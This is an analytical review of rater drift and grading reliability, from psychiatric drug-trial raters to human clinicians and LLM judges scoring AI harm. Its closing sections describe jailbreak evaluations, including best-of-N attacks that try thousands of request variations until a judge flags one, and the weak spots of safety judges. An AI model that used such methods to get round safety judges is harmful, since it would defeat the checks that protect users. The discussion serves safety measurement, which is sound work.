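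Rothman and colleagues found that only some of the raters drifted. That fits the small change in the ICC but doesn't easily explain the concordance. If a fifth of the raters made nearly all the new errors, they would have missed the experts' standard on about 60% of their ratings. Reporting the average signed difference from the experts' scores would have helped separate these explanations.

The first test also came right after training, when the rules were fresh. If raters had to pass it, some passed by luck and would do worse on a second test. The same problem affects a study at a Texas community mental health center. Trainers there retested 36 case managers who had met the standard for reliable rating, and 12 no longer met it. Of 29 who had failed the first test and then received individual training, 16 passed the second. Drift would explain the first result and successful training the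 second, but luck on a test of a few short interviews would explain both.

All five researchers on the Hamilton study worked for ProPhase, which benefits if sponsors worry about drift. The small change in the ICC does little to support that worry, which is some reason to believe the numbers.

### Three years on a children's scale

*Training and Maintaining System-Wide Reliability in Outcome Management* (Barwick, Urajnik and Moore, 2012) found much less change over a longer period. The study followed mental health workers in Ontario who used the Child and Adolescent Functional Assessment Scale. Workers score a child's difficulties in eight areas, such as school and self-harm, as 0, 10, 20 or 30, so the maximum total is 240. To certify, they scored ten written case histories, and they scored ten more after one year and again after three. Among workers trained by the province's central team,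 the correlation between their totals and the standard scores was 0.990 at first, 0.989 after one year and 0.986 after three.

A correlation can't detect a uniform shift, so the whole group could have become harsher or more lenient without changing these figures. The ICC in the Hamilton study has a similar limitation, but that study's concordance figure could reveal a shared shift. Barwick and colleagues have no comparable figure for the years after certification.

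The case histories were also easier to score than real children, because everything the worker needed was on the page and they didn't have to interview anyone. Barwick and colleagues cite earlier research in which the scale's reliability was 0.90 for written cases and 0.66 for real ones. Only 193 of the 315 workers in the main group took the three-year test, and they may have been the ones who used the scale most. They had also done the one-year exercise by then, so their results are weak evidence about raters who get no refresher.

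Agreement on individual areas moved in both directions. For behavior toward others, the correlation fell from 0.953 to 0.885 after a year and was back at 0.945 after three. For school, it rose from 0.956 to 0.982. Differences in difficulty between sets of cases could explain the dip and recovery, but steady drift wouldn't. Barwick and colleagues accept that some of these changes may be spurious, and they moved toward recertifying workers every two years instead of every year. They belonged to the hospital team that ran the province's training and had to score all the exercises, so unlike a company that sells retraining, they had a practical reason to want less of it.

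### Agreement that improves during a trial

*Quality Assurance of Depression Ratings in Psychiatric Clinical Trials* (Sapko, Kolesar and colleagues, 2024) describes an unusually closely supervised trial of NRX101, a drug for bipolar depression in patients with suicidal thoughts or behavior. Site raters recorded their MADRS interviews. Within a day or two, one of three reviewers employed by the drug's developer scored each recording without knowing the site rater's score. If the totals differed by more than three points, the reviewer called the site rater to discuss the interview and retrained the rater if necessary.

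Across 236 pairs of ratings, 94.5% were within three points. Agreement was lowest at baseline, at 87.93%, and reached 100% at the last visit. The table gives the counts:

| Visit | Pairs | More than 3 points apart | Site rater higher | Site rater lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (baseline) | 58 | 7 | 39 | 13 |
| 3 | 48 | 3 | 24 | 15 |
| 4 | 51 | 2 | 26 | 15 |
| 5 | 37 | 1 | 22 | 10 |
| 6 (end) | 42 | 0 | 22 | 11 |

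Sapko and colleagues think the feedback probably caused the improvement. A fall from seven large disagreements to none is unlikely to be due to chance alone. But the table sorts ratings by the patient's visit, not by how much feedback the rater had received. If a patient joined late, the site rater might already have had months of feedback by the baseline interview. If raters inflate scores to get patients into a trial, agreement will be worst at baseline however experienced they are. Patients also tend to have milder symptoms by the end, which leaves less to disagree about.

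Talking through disagreements could also have moved the reviewers toward the site raters. If so, the two groups would agree more without either becoming more accurate, which is another case of shared drift. Someone who took no part in those discussions could have checked for this by scoring a sample of early and late recordings in random order.

The last two columns show that raters can meet a pass mark and still differ in a consistent direction. At the final visit, every pair was within three points, but site raters still gave the higher score twice as often as the lower one. The feedback may have removed the large disagreements but left a small, consistent tendency for site raters to score higher.

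*Examining the Impact of Ongoing Assessment Feedback on Site Rater Performance* (Baldwin, Avrumson and colleagues, 2015) compared raters' errors before and after feedback in a schizophrenia trial. Reviewers read the paperwork from screening and baseline visits and emailed the rater a list of errors. The 27 raters, all lead investigators at their clinics, made an estimated 4.0 errors per visit before feedback and 1.2 afterwards.

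The typical rater in that trial had one visit before feedback and five after it, so the comparison is largely between a rater's first patient and later ones. People make more mistakes the first time they follow a new protocol. Baldwin and colleagues adjusted for the visit number, but most raters began receiving feedback right after their first visit, so the effects of feedback and practice are hard to separate. The errors also included skipped procedures and missing notes, which don't necessarily make a score wrong. Baldwin and colleagues worked for Worldwide Clinical Trials, the research company that supplied the feedback, and acknowledged that they could not show cause and effect without a control group.

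In the five depression trials that Targum and Catania analyzed, reviewers phoned raters whose scores were often far from the reviewers' own. Almost all of those raters agreed more closely with the reviewers afterwards, and the trials dropped three who didn't. The calls may not have caused the improvement, because raters picked out for their worst results usually do better next time anyway.

Better agreement wouldn't guarantee a better trial either. Two trials of balovaptan, an experimental drug for autism, gave refresher training to raters whose recordings showed poor scoring. *Large multicenter randomized trials in autism* (Jacob, Anagnostou and colleagues, 2022) reports that patients on placebo still improved and that the drug did no better. Balovaptan may not work, so these trials can't show whether the retraining would have helped detect a drug that does.

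### Raters who know they are being tested

Raters may also score more carefully when tested than on an ordinary day. Taplin and Reid (1973), in *Effects of Instructional Set and Experimenter Influence On Observer Reliability*, trained 18 students to code the behavior of mothers and children on videotape. Training ended when a student averaged at least 70% agreement with the expert codes over two consecutive days. They then randomly split the students into three groups. They told the first group that its work would not be checked, the second that there would be announced spot checks, and the third that a random fifth of its sheets would be checked later. They actually checked every student's work in every session.

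Agreement fell by an average of 16% as soon as training ended and then stayed roughly level. The three groups did not differ significantly overall. Students in the spot-check group scored better on the announced days than on the days around them, so those checks overstated their usual performance.

Some of the drop may be due to chance, since students left training after two good days, which may have been partly luck. With six students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit from random checks. It also tested only the expectation of being checked, because no student got feedback after training. Drift usually means a gradual change, but these students' performance dropped suddenly and then leveled off. A mid-study session that raters know is a test could miss such a drop entirely. Reviewing recordings of routine interviews should give a more realistic picture,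 especially if raters don't know which recordings someone will score.

### How rarely trials report reliability or drift

Most published trials don't report enough for readers to judge rater drift or the effect of retraining. *An old but still burning problem* (Berendsen, Verdegaal and colleagues, 2020) reviewed the reports of 179 double-blind antidepressant trials published since 2000. Eight (4.5%) gave a figure for agreement between raters, and nine more mentioned a reliability check but gave no figure. Fifty (27.9%) mentioned rater training, counting reports that stated only that raters were trained.

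An earlier survey covered 63 trials of depression treatments published between 1996 and 2000 in two leading psychiatric journals. Twelve reported reliability, six described how they trained raters, and three addressed drift. Few gave the length of enrollment, but among those that did, the median was three years for single-center trials and four and a half years for multicenter trials.

Berendsen and colleagues conclude that reporting of reliability has become worse. But the earlier survey used two journals chosen for their strict standards, and the later one took trials from a much wider range, so the choice of journals may explain the decline. Berendsen and colleagues also didn't ask investigators whether they had done checks they didn't report. They declared no conflicts of interest, which is unusual in research on this subject.

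A published reliability figure can be very weak evidence that raters agree. *Disentangling Anhedonia and Self-Stigma in Schizophrenia Using Bayesian Network Analysis* reports an ICC of 0.92 for PANSS totals, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.88 to 0.95, among three psychiatrists who met regularly to watch for drift. But the psychiatrists had scored only three interviews together, and with so few, the interval should run from about 0.4 to almost 1.

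Without reliability data, a failed trial can be impossible to interpret. In one trial of fluoxetine in 671 older patients with depression, raters trained only once, and nobody measured how well they agreed. The trial found no significant benefit on the Hamilton scale. Results at its 29 clinics ranged from 1.84 standard deviations in favor of fluoxetine to 0.91 in favor of placebo, a spread of 2.75. With about 23 patients per clinic, chance alone would produce a spread of around 1.7. Inconsistent rating might account for some of the rest, but so might differences in the patients or in clinic size.

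### The missing comparison

None of these psychiatric studies compared retrained raters with raters who weren't retrained. Opler and colleagues say that controlled comparisons are rare because sponsors don't want to use different methods within one trial. *Training and Quality Assurance with the Brief Psychiatric Rating-Scale* (Ventura, 1993) reported that trainees in a program at the University of California, Los Angeles reached high reliability and kept it, but that doesn't show how they would have done without the program.

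A randomized trial in medical education tested initial training for doctors who grade trainees' work with patients. The training workshop did not make the doctors' scores more accurate or bring them into closer agreement. Grading a trainee differs from scoring depression, and a single workshop differs from regular recalibration, but the result is a reason not to assume that training works.

A similar experiment in psychiatry would be practical. After the initial certification, sponsors could randomly assign clinics to regular recalibration or to none. Reviewers who don't know which clinics were recalibrated could then score a sample of each rater's routine recordings. If 13% of raters fell below the standard without recalibration and 5% with it, the experiment would need about 400 raters, split evenly between the two groups, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The five trials that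 Targum and Catania analyzed had 397 site raters in total.

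## Human graders of AI harm

Developers often hire graders through crowdsourcing sites or for short projects, so these graders may have less training than raters in a drug trial. Some tend to give higher scores than others, and even experienced clinicians can disagree sharply about what a chatbot should say to someone who is suicidal. Laboratory experiments suggest that graders' standards could also shift as harmful answers become rarer, but nobody seems to have tested this on people who grade AI. There also seems to be little evidence on whether graders become more lenient when their employer wants to release a model, or when they know which model wrote an answer.

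### Strict and lenient graders

Educational testing has a standard method for separating a strict marker from a weak essay, called the many-facet Rasch model. It treats each score as the joint result of the thing being graded, the question the grader had to answer about it, and the grader. For a harm scale, the formula is:

log(chance of score k ÷ chance of score k − 1) = harmfulness of the answer − difficulty of the question − severity of the grader − height of step k

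The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds that a grader gives a particular score instead of the one below it. A question is difficult if few answers score high on it. Whether a text calls for genocide is a more difficult question than whether it is insulting, because fewer texts call for genocide. The height of a step is how much extra harmfulness it takes to reach the next score. A severe grader is reluctant to give high scores, which on a harm scale means being lenient toward the model.

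Suppose two graders score the same answer as 0 (harmless), 1 (somewhat harmful) or 2 (seriously harmful). The answer's harmfulness is 0.5, the question's difficulty is 0, and the two steps are at −1 and 1. Grader A has a severity of −0.5, so the log-odds are 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 = 2 for a score of 1 over 0, and 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0 for a score of 2 over 1. Grader B has a severity of 0.5, which makes the log-odds 1 and −1. As probabilities, these are:

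| | Score 0 | Score 1 | Score 2 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A | 6% | 47% | 47% | 1.4 |
| Grader B | 21% | 58% | 21% | 1.0 |

If A graded one model and B graded another, and both models gave only answers like this one, the first model would seem to give seriously harmful answers more than twice as often as the second.

Fitting the formula to many scores gives an estimate of each answer's harmfulness, adjusted for who graded it. This works only if the graders' work overlaps. If grader A sees only the first model's answers and grader B only the second's, no formula can distinguish a strict grader from a harmful model. Assigning answers to graders at random avoids most of the problem without any modeling. Neither method helps if all the graders are too lenient, because the formula compares graders only with each other. Shared leniency matters to a developer with a fixed release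 limit, such as 5% harmful answers.

*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) applied the formula to scores from 15 trained raters, who had graded news summaries, most of them written by AI models, for quality rather than harm. Three raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly harsh, and one of the harsh raters also tended to score near the middle of the seven-point scale. In the raw averages, a model called T5 ranked first among the AI models. After the correction, two models trained on human feedback ranked above both T5 and the summaries written by people.

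Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that some models had looked good only because lenient raters scored them. That is hard to believe, because most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so a lenient rater should have helped every model about equally. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also fit the formula to each model separately, because they couldn't estimate a version covering all the models at once. Separate fits may not share a zero point, so ranking models by them is risky. They call their work a proof of concept, and it is better evidence that raters differ than that the corrected ranking is right.

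### Language models on a human scale

A Rasch scale built from human ratings can also show how a language model's standards compare with people's. The Measuring Hate Speech corpus contains 50,070 social media comments, which 11,143 people rated on ten questions, ranging from whether a comment is respectful to whether it calls for genocide. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) kept the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties at the values estimated from the human ratings, then added nine language models as raters.

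All nine models labeled comments as hateful more readily than the median person did. In a larger set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to do so less readily (the correlation between capability and severity was 0.52). That brings them closer to the median person, though that person isn't necessarily right.

A single measure of each model's severity misses much of the variation in how it rated comments. Given their overall severity, the models were more likely than expected to call a comment hate speech, but mostly less likely to say that it dehumanized anyone or called for violence or genocide. Their ratings also varied with the group a comment was about. All nine models were more likely than expected to rate comments about Muslims as hateful, while most were less likely to do so for comments about gay people. Correcting a model's scores by a fixed amount would therefore leave errors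 that depend on the topic.

The same may be true of human graders. Sachdeva and Boudol cite earlier work in which people labeled comments differently when the comments targeted a group they identified with. A grader who is strict about one kind of harm and relaxed about another doesn't fit the basic Rasch model, which assumes that a grader's severity is the same for everything.

### When harmful answers become rare

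A grader's severity can also change over time. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018), 48 students looked at 800 computer-generated faces, one at a time, and decided whether each person was a threat. For half the students, the share of faces from the threatening half of the range fell from 50% to 6% during the task. These students began to call some faces threatening that they would earlier have judged harmless, while the other students' judgments stayed the same.

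In another experiment, 84 students judged 240 short research proposals as if they sat on an ethics committee. When the share of unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, students began rejecting ambiguous proposals they would have approved earlier. Levari and colleagues also tried warning people about the change, telling them to be consistent, and paying them for consistency. None of these measures removed the effect, but the researchers tested them only on a simpler task, judging whether dots were blue or purple.

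If people who grade AI harm behave the same way, a model's improvement will look smaller than it is. Suppose a model gives 500 answers, of which 50 are clearly harmful and 50 are borderline. Graders label all the clearly harmful answers and 10 of the borderline ones as harmful, a rate of 12%. The next model gives only 5 clearly harmful answers but still 50 borderline ones. By the old standard, 15 of its answers are harmful, a rate of 3%. If the graders have widened their idea of harm and now label 25 of the borderline answers harmful, the rate is 6%, and the model fails a 5% limit it should have met.

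The students had no written rules, however, and a rubric with clear anchors might keep graders' standards from shifting. A large body of research has also found the opposite effect, in which people who search for something rare, such as a tumor on a scan, usually become less willing to say they have found it. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* describes both effects and suggests that which one occurs can depend on whether people are told after each judgment if they were right.

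*How one block of trials influences the next* reports a large online study of this using pictures of skin lesions. With feedback, participants flagged fewer lesions when disease was rare. Without feedback, they flagged slightly more, as Levari and colleagues would predict, but the difference was not statistically significant. So the widening effect may be weak in tasks with a right answer.

Most AI graders probably don't get feedback on every answer, because a developer who knew the correct labels wouldn't need graders. *When experience does not promote expertise* makes the same point about security staff who check for fake IDs. But some graders get regular feedback on test items with known labels. If nearly all of those items are safe, the feedback could teach graders to expect safe answers and miss harmful ones. That would be more dangerous than flagging safe answers as harmful, because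 it makes a model look safer than it is.

A developer could avoid both effects by mixing in old harmful answers, so that the share of harmful material stays about the same from one model to the next. In the experiments by Levari and colleagues, people's standards didn't change when the mix stayed the same. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* describes a related remedy from visual search. Short periods of searching with common targets and feedback made people more willing to report rare targets afterwards.

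No published experiment seems to have tested for widening among content moderators or AI graders. A developer could easily run one by giving two groups of graders the same borderline answers early and late in a batch, and reducing the share of clearly harmful answers for only one group.

### Clinicians grading chatbots

Some of the best data on expert graders come from conversations about suicide, self-harm and psychosis. Three groups of clinicians have graded chatbots' responses in these conversations, with very different levels of agreement.

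OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses and agreed on whether a response was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. This raw agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.42 to 0.54 if half the responses were undesirable, but only 0.09 to 0.28 if one in five were.

The clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesired responses from a new version of GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o. Random disagreement tends to make a difference between models look smaller, so it doesn't undermine this result. Two clinicians who each mislabeled 15% of responses at random would agree about 75% of the time, which is within the range of agreement OpenAI reported. If the true rate of undesired responses fell by 60%, from 40% to 16%, those clinicians would record a fall of only 39%, from 43% to 26%. A shared preference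 for the newer model could make the difference look larger, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't state whether the clinicians knew which model they were grading. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports further gains in safety but no new figure for agreement between clinicians.

Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, found much better agreement. They tested VERA-MH, a benchmark from the mental health company Spring Health that measures how chatbots treat users at risk of suicide. Six clinicians graded 90 conversations in which a language model played the user. Three clinicians graded each conversation, without knowing which chatbot was in it. They rated each of five aspects of safety as "best practice", "suboptimal" with low potential for harm, "high potential for harm" or "not relevant".

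Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works for more than two graders, was 0.77. All three clinicians agreed on 75% of the ratings, and any two of them agreed on 83%. *VERA-MH* (2026), a later paper on the benchmark, repeats the 0.77, although the figure comes from an earlier version of the rubric.

When two clinicians disagreed, most often one chose "best practice" and the other chose "high potential for harm". The rubric may explain some of these splits, because it gives the worst rating for a single serious failure. Two clinicians can agree about nearly everything in a conversation and still choose opposite ends of the scale if only one of them thinks the chatbot should have asked directly about suicide.

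Bentley and colleagues also checked for drift. Alpha was 0.81 after the first 30 conversations, 0.78 after 60 and 0.77 after all 90, and they concluded that agreement did not change meaningfully. But these figures are cumulative, so alpha in each of the last two sets of 30 must have been around 0.75 to bring the total down to 0.77. Each set also came from a different chatbot, so the later conversations may have been harder to grade. Even steady agreement wouldn't rule out drift, because the graders could have drifted together.

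*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) found far lower agreement among three psychiatrists. After a 90-minute calibration session, the psychiatrists scored 360 chatbot responses on eight qualities, without knowing which model had written each response. The ICC for a single rater was between 0.09 and 0.30, depending on the quality. The psychiatrists disagreed most on responses about hallucinations and suicidal thoughts and least on those about ADHD.

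| | Graders | Material | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Psychiatrists and psychologists | Over 1,800 responses | 71–77% raw agreement |
| Bentley and colleagues | Six clinicians, three per conversation | 90 simulated conversations | Alpha 0.77 (83% raw agreement between pairs) |
| Jafari and colleagues | Three psychiatrists | 360 responses | ICC 0.09–0.30 |

The low ICCs make the psychiatrists' ratings look further apart than they were. Their ratings differed from the group's average by about half a point on a five-point scale, 0.60 for suicidal thoughts and 0.46 for ADHD. The ICC would also be low if most responses were about equally good. The version of the ICC that Jafari and colleagues used also counts a constant difference in severity between raters as disagreement, and the Rasch model could correct for that difference.

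It could not correct the scores for boundaries, meaning how clearly the chatbot conveyed its own limits. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the responses a 2, and scores that are nearly all the same provide almost no information about which responses are better, however they are adjusted. Of the 170 responses that a second psychiatrist gave a 4, the first gave 163 a 2. In interviews, the first said that a good score required the chatbot to remind the user that it was an AI and not a professional. The second was satisfied if the chatbot suggested professional help and didn't claim to be giving therapy.

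Jafari and colleagues argue that the psychiatrists were following three coherent clinical philosophies, one centered on avoiding harm, one on keeping the person engaged, and one on cultural context. The interviews support this for boundaries. But only one psychiatrist represents each philosophy, so we can't separate it from that person's habits. Part of the argument depends on which way the harm scale runs. Jafari and colleagues say that 5 is the best score on every scale, then treat the strictest psychiatrist's average of 4.73 for severity of harm as a sign that this psychiatrist saw the most harm. It seems more likely that this psychiatrist found the responses nearly harmless but inadequate in other ways.

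The VERA-MH clinicians agreed so much better partly because they all worked for the same company, while Jafari and colleagues chose psychiatrists with different specialties and outlooks. The VERA-MH rubric also settles some of the questions that divided the psychiatrists. Under the rubric, failing to tell or remind users that they are talking to an AI is suboptimal, so a clinician who considers the reminder unnecessary should still mark it as missing. Such rules improve agreement by moving the decision from the graders to the people who wrote the rubric. High agreement on a detailed rubric is therefore weak evidence that clinicians agree about how a chatbot should behave.

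### When disagreement is information

The main objection to bringing graders into line with one central standard is that they may disagree about whether an AI's answer is harmful because they have different values or face different risks. In a drug trial, by contrast, two raters who disagree about a patient's sadness are trying to measure the same thing, and at least one of them is wrong. Instructions for finding a person's address from a photograph may seem harmless to most graders but dangerous to one who is hiding from a violent former partner. If recalibration teaches her to score like everyone else, the developer loses her warning that the instructions could endanger people in her situation.

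Researchers built the DICES dataset to study this kind of disagreement. It contains many ratings of the same chatbot conversations by people of different backgrounds. According to Jafari and colleagues' summary, graders disagreed substantially about safety, and their demographic characteristics predicted part of the disagreement. The average of such ratings may not reflect what any group thinks.

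Rewarding agreement may also discourage dissenters from rating the cases where they would be most useful. On the social network X, volunteers rate notes that add context to posts. In October 2022, X began scoring volunteers on how well their ratings matched each note's final status. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) reports that controversial notes then fell as a share of the notes minority users rated, by 7.5 percentage points relative to other users. Something else may have changed at the same time, but we would expect this result if people avoid contested notes when disagreement lowers their scores.

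However, graders also disagree because they misread answers, get tired, or change their minds, and a central standard helps reduce those errors. In a single round of grading, such errors can look identical to differences in values. Suppose 100 people grade an answer and 20 label it harmful. Those 20 may consistently see a danger that the other 80 don't. Or all 100 may be unsure, each with a one in five chance of labeling it harmful on any given day.

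Asking everyone to grade the answer again, after enough time to forget it, would distinguish the two cases. In the first case, everyone would give the same label again. In the second, a mostly different 20 people would label the answer harmful, and only 68% of people would repeat their label. Bentley and colleagues ran each of their LLM judges five times on the same conversations, but they don't report having any clinician grade a conversation twice. Jafari and colleagues don't report repeat ratings either, so neither study shows how much of the disagreement came from individual clinicians being inconsistent.

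If graders are inconsistent with themselves, better training or a clearer rubric may help. If they are consistent but differ from each other, the next step is to check whether the differences follow groups, which requires several graders from each group. *Modeling Multi-Rates Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT* describes a method that groups graders by how they label the same texts, then gives each group its own scale for how racist a text is. This avoids assuming that everyone of the same age or ethnicity thinks alike.

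The main difficulty is the number of ratings needed. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2026) found that for many common measures, even five to ten ratings per item are too few for reliable significance tests. If 20% of one group and 50% of another would label an answer harmful, a developer would need about 40 graders from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference on that answer alone. Pooling similar answers would reduce the number of graders needed.

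Collecting extra human ratings only for contested answers would be cheaper, but disagreement among LLM judges may not be a good way to find those answers. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 language models with eight human raters on summaries of news articles. It estimated how hard each case was for each group to judge by how far the group's ratings strayed from a Rasch model's predictions. The correlation between difficulty for people and difficulty for models was only 0.145.

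A developer still has to choose one standard when it decides whether to release a model, but separate results for each group would at least show whose judgment it is overruling. How much weight each group deserves depends on the question. More clinicians or more training may never settle whether a chatbot should remind a suicidal user that it is an AI, because the answer depends partly on values. But if graders are checking whether an answer about chemical weapons names the right materials, which is a matter of fact, a chemist's label should count for more than the labels of many graders who can't tell.

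## LLM safety judges checked against human labels

When many people share the grading, strict and lenient graders partly cancel each other out. A developer that sends every answer to one LLM judge doesn't get this averaging. Like a trial's only central rater, the judge is consistent, but an error in its standard affects every result. Some studies find that LLM judges agree with people about as well as people agree with each other, while another found accuracy close to chance. Much of the difference seems to come from which answers the researchers had people label.

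### How a judge's mistakes change the harmful-response rate

A judge's sensitivity is the share of truly harmful answers that it labels harmful. Its specificity is the share of harmless answers that it labels harmless. Together with the true rate of harmful answers, they determine the rate a developer will see:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

The first part of the sum is the harmful answers the judge catches, and the second is the harmless answers it flags by mistake. Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 grades 2,000 answers from each of two models. The last column shows the safer model again, with a lower specificity:

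| | Safer model | Less safe model | Safer model, specificity 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 5% | 10% | 5% |
| Harmful answers flagged | 80 of 100 | 160 of 200 | 80 of 100 |
| Harmless answers flagged | 95 of 1,900 | 90 of 1,800 | 190 of 1,900 |
| Observed rate | 8.75% | 12.5% | 13.5% |

In the first two columns, both models look more harmful than they are but rank in the right order. The gap between them shrinks from 5 points to 3.75 because the judge's errors multiply every difference by sensitivity + specificity − 1 (Youden's J), which is 0.75 here. A model that never gave a harmful answer would still score 5% with this judge. When more than 20% of a model's answers are harmful, missed harmful answers outnumber false alarms, and the model looks safer than it is.

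The last column shows the results if the judge makes more mistakes on one model. Perhaps the safer model explains its refusals at length and names the materials it won't discuss, and the judge wrongly labels those refusals harmful. A five-point drop in specificity for that model alone is enough to reverse the ranking. The equivalent in a drug trial is a rater who scores the drug and placebo groups differently. A similar drop in sensitivity would matter much less, because only 5% of the model's answers are harmful.

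### Correcting the rate with human labels

A developer who knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity can solve the formula for the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

An observed rate of 8.75% then gives (0.0875 − 0.05) ÷ 0.75, or 5%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for LLM judges. The method assumes the judge does better than random guessing, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out. If the judge guesses at random, J is zero and the formula requires dividing by zero.

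The two error rates have to come from a human-labeled sample. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of scientific peer review, GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of review items were similar. It recognized 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, and the researchers used those rates to correct its results on 65,704 pairs. The labeled sample contained no pairs of two human-written items, so the researchers had to assume that the judge made mistakes at the same rate on those.

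That assumption can fail badly when a developer compares models. In the example above, a developer who assumed a specificity of 0.95 for both models would correct the safer model's 13.5% to 11.3% and the other model's 12.5% to 10%. The safer model would still look worse, and the false gap would grow from 1.0 to 1.3 percentage points.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal of this kind in real data, although the judges were marking exam answers as right or wrong, not as harmful or safe. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.18 for one model's answers and 0.53 for the other's. Using the same error rates for both models gave a confident result in the wrong direction. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model before trusting a shared correction, but this takes much of the labeling effort that sharing was meant to save.

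Prediction-powered inference avoids borrowing error rates from another model. People label a random sample of the model's answers, and the judge labels all of them:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all answers − judge's rate in the sample)

The weight λ is usually between 0 and 1, and is smaller for a worse judge. Suppose the judge flags 8.75% of 10,000 answers. In a random sample of 500, it flags 9.4% and people label 5.6% harmful. The share of harmful answers seems slightly higher in the sample than in the full set, so the estimate should be a little below 5.6%. With a λ of 0.4, which is about the best value for this judge, the estimate is 5.6 + 0.4 × (8.75 − 9.4), or 5.3%.

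The methods differ in how much they get out of the same 500 human labels. For a model with a true rate of 5%, the approximate margins of error are:

| Method | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±1.9 points |
| Judge's rate, corrected with the formula | ±2.8 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±1.6 points |

The formula gives a worse estimate than the human labels alone, because a one-point error in the estimated specificity moves the result by about 1.3 points. Prediction-powered inference does better, but the judge's 10,000 labels add only about as much precision as another 230 human labels. A more accurate judge would add more, but with this one, a developer close to a 5% limit would still need thousands of human labels to tell 5% from 6%.

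### Answers that judges get wrong

All of these corrections require people to label some of the answers the judge called safe as well as those it flagged. The largest recent audit, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn and colleagues, 2026), left out the answers called safe. Schwinn and colleagues sent 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test, to four open-weight models using five attack methods. A judge called StrongREJECT scored the answers, and people then labeled 6,642 of those it had flagged as harmful.

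The human graders agreed with StrongREJECT on 1,437 of these answers, about 22%, and labeled the other 5,205 harmless. Schwinn and colleagues then tested four other judges on 2,746 of the answers, split evenly between harmful and harmless for each combination of model and attack. The judges averaged between 50% and 60% accuracy, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

The judges' accuracy depended on the combination of model and attack. On undisguised requests, HarmBench's judge correctly judged 45% of the answers from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. Changing the score at which a judge calls an answer harmful wouldn't have helped much. For one judge, the chance that a harmful answer scored higher than a harmless one ranged from 48% to 64% depending on the attack, and guessing would give 50%.

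False positives distort results most when an attack makes many attempts. The best-of-N attack tries up to 10,000 variations of a request and counts as a success if the judge flags any of the answers. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand would almost certainly flag at least one of 10,000 harmless answers. In one comparison of attacks, best-of-N had the highest success rate before correction and the lowest after it.

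Schwinn and colleagues corrected the success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that people also considered harmful. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) recommends the same correction, along with reporting the judge's precision and recall (another name for sensitivity) in papers. The correction removes false alarms but does not add back the harm the judge missed. In the first example above, it would lower the safer model's observed rate from 8.75% to 4%, below the true rate of 5%. Precision also changes with the true rate. The same judge has a precision of 46% on the safer model and 64% on the less safe one, so a developer can't measure precision on one model and apply it to another.

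The result about coin flips needs more caution than the result about false positives. The study labeled only answers that StrongREJECT had flagged, which is like rescoring only the patients a site rater had admitted. StrongREJECT had therefore wrongly flagged every harmless answer in the study, so these answers were probably harder than average for the other judges too. A judge might correctly pass 99% of easy harmless answers, such as plain refusals, but only half of those that StrongREJECT wrongly flags. If the easy ones made up 95% of the harmless answers in a test, the judge's specificity there would be about 97%, but on the harmless answers in this study it would be about 50%, no better than a coin flip.

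That is less reassuring for attacks such as best-of-N, because thousands of attempts are likely to produce some of the difficult answers. The study also can't show how much harm the judges miss overall, since nobody labeled the answers StrongREJECT had passed.

The judges were also older classifiers, one of them built on Llama 2, so the results may not apply to current frontier models used as judges. The human graders labeled an answer harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions wouldn't have worked. A judge that labeled an answer harmful only if its instructions were useful could disagree with the graders and still be correct by its own standard.

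The four judges often made the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of using several. One judge's accuracy fell from 54% to 17% on the answers that the other three all got wrong. It would have stayed near 54% if the judges' mistakes were independent and the human labels were correct. A few of the answers counted as wrong may have been mislabeled, since a second check of 90 labels found 95% agreement.

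### Studies in which judges agree well with people

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) checked its judge on both flagged and unflagged answers. The judge agreed with 89.0% of the 600 human labels. It wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless answers but missed 23.6% of harmful ones.

These errors would make successful attacks look weaker than they are. On the leaderboard, the research organization FAR.AI calls an attack universal if it succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one area, such as chemical weapons. If the same error rates applied to every attack and nobody corrected for them, an attack would need a true success rate of about 98% to reach 75% on the judge's labels. The leaderboard may therefore miss some universal attacks, the opposite of the inflation that Schwinn and colleagues found.

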